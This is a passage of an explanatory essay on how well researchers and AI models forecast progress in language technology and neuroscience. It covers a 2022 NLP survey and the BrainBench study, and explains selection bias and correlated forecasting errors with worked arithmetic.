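| Existing techniques, scaled up with the computing and data available this century, will solve practically any important problem in language technology | 17% | Open, but scaling has achieved far more than most respondents seem to have expected |
| Some important problems will need explicit representations of linguistic structure | 50% | Open, but leading models work without them |
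| Some important problems will need strong built-in biases designed by experts, such as a universal grammar | 51% | Open, with little support so far |
| Findings from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science will clearly have inspired one or more of the five systems that researchers cite most in 2030 | 61% | Due in 2030 |

The first three statements are hard to score. A single stubborn problem would be enough to make the second or third true. The first has until the end of the century to come true, and it also depends on what counts as an existing technique. Much of the progress in reasoning since 2024 came from rewarding models for correct answers, so someone who disagreed with it in 2022 could argue that scale alone was not enough. But half the respondents expected that linguistic structure would be needed, and nobody had to add it to get models that translate, summarise and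 answer questions well.

Most of these respondents built or studied language systems for a living. Their answers show that Chomsky's followers were not the only people with doubts about scale, and that many engineers also expected linguistics to matter more than it has. Comparing only linguists' forecasts with what happened would make linguists look unusually mistaken.

There are fewer surveys of people who study minds. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers, some of them in cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. The survey was about what researchers mean by "intelligence" and provides no forecasts to score. The 312 neuroscientists who gave dates for brain emulation did make forecasts, but about copying brains rather than about AI, and none of the dates has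 arrived.

### BrainBench

Neuroscientists have taken part in one large scored test of prediction, called BrainBench. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 abstracts from the 2023 issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Volunteers with expertise in neuroscience wrote a second version of each, changing the result but not the background or method. For example, they might write that activity in a brain region decreased when it had increased. Participants had to pick the real abstract.

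The researchers recruited 202 neuroscientists and kept the answers of 171, who had an average of ten years' experience. They excluded the others for failing simple attention checks, never using the rating scales, or admitting to cheating. Each participant judged nine pairs, six written by people and three by GPT-4. For the language models, the researchers measured each model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the text) on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice.

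The neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent and the 15 models 81.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Luo and colleagues counted only answers from people whose self-rated expertise on that study was in the top fifth, the human score rose only to 66.2 percent. The models could have seen the papers in training, but the researchers found no sign that they had memorised them. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, excluding the test papers, also beat the human experts.

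Both people and models were right more often when they were more confident. Luo and colleagues call this good calibration, but calibration usually has a stricter meaning: a forecaster who says 70 percent is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who was far too confident about everything could still pass the BrainBench check if her surest answers were right most often.

BrainBench tests forecasting within neuroscience. A participant who knows how a brain region usually responds can apply that knowledge directly to the study in front of her. To forecast when a machine will write a good novel, she would also need an assumption about what the machine must have in common with a brain, and BrainBench does not test such assumptions. A neuroscientist could therefore answer every BrainBench question correctly and still be badly wrong about AI, or do badly on BrainBench and forecast AI well.

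The result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on credentials, since people with ten years in a field predicted its results only modestly better than chance. But they were choosing between short summaries without looking anything up, and would probably do better with more time and information.

The models in the study are now old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several newer models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. In a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI programs by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

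### Why a tally of famous names misleads

Researchers who make public forecasts are not a random sample of their fields, but without a proper comparison, people tend to judge whole fields by their best-known members, such as Marcus among the sceptics and Hinton among the optimists. In the 2022 survey, respondents guessed on average that 47 percent of their colleagues would agree with the statement about scaling, but 17 percent did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion may not have reflected what most researchers thought. Someone who judged the field by its most prominent members would probably have overestimated agreement too.

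Surveys can have this problem too. More than a third of the respondents in 2022 had heard about the survey through Twitter. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, which covers a survey done at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, points out that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about when human-level AI will arrive.

Many famous claims also have no date or clear test. Murphy and colleagues point out that when a question is ambiguous, people with opposite views can each claim to have been more accurate. Even people who fill in the same questionnaire may interpret a question differently. At the 2009 conference, some participants asked which version of the Turing test the organisers meant, and the organisers encouraged them to think of a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one. It is unclear which version the other participants had in mind.

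Memory adds another bias. Suppose 32 schools of thought each guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions about the future of AI by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all five right:

32 × (1/2)⁵ = 1

If 32 schools of thought made their forecasts by coin toss, historians would want to know what the most successful school had understood, and would mostly forget the other 31. The connectionists had better reasons for their forecasts than a coin toss, but the same selection bias makes their record look better than it is.

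It's also easy to overcount forecasters who share a theory. Imagine ten scientists from one school who forecast the year in which a machine will first hold a normal conversation. Their shared theory typically puts all of them wrong by 15 years in the same direction, and each adds a separate personal error of about 5 years. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the typical error of one scientist is:

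√(15² + 5²) = √250 ≈ 15.8 years

Averaging the ten forecasts reduces the personal errors but leaves the shared one as it was:

√(15² + 5²/10) = √227.5 ≈ 15.1 years

If all the ten scientists' errors had been independent, averaging their forecasts would have cut the typical error to √(250/10), or 5 years. Instead, their average is only about as accurate as the average of 250 ÷ 227.5, or about 1.1, independent forecasters.

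The same thing happens when someone counts correct and incorrect forecasts. If ten people each toss their own coin to answer a yes-or-no question, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024, so ten correct answers would be impressive. If all ten take their answer from one theory that is no better than a coin toss, the chance that all ten are right is 1 in 2.

Real schools are less uniform than this. In the 2022 survey, people who thought that language models could understand language tended to reject the claim that linguistic structure is necessary, but the correlation was only −0.38, where −1 would be perfect opposition. The tournament's participants evidently didn't all make the same errors either, because the median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

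BrainBench gives a clearer example of forecasters who are not independent. The models tended to find the same pairs hard, with an average correlation of 0.75, while the correlation between a model and the neuroscientists was 0.15. Adding a neuroscientist to a group of models can therefore help more than adding another model, even though the neuroscientist is less accurate. Luo and colleagues report that combining human and machine judgements did better than either alone.
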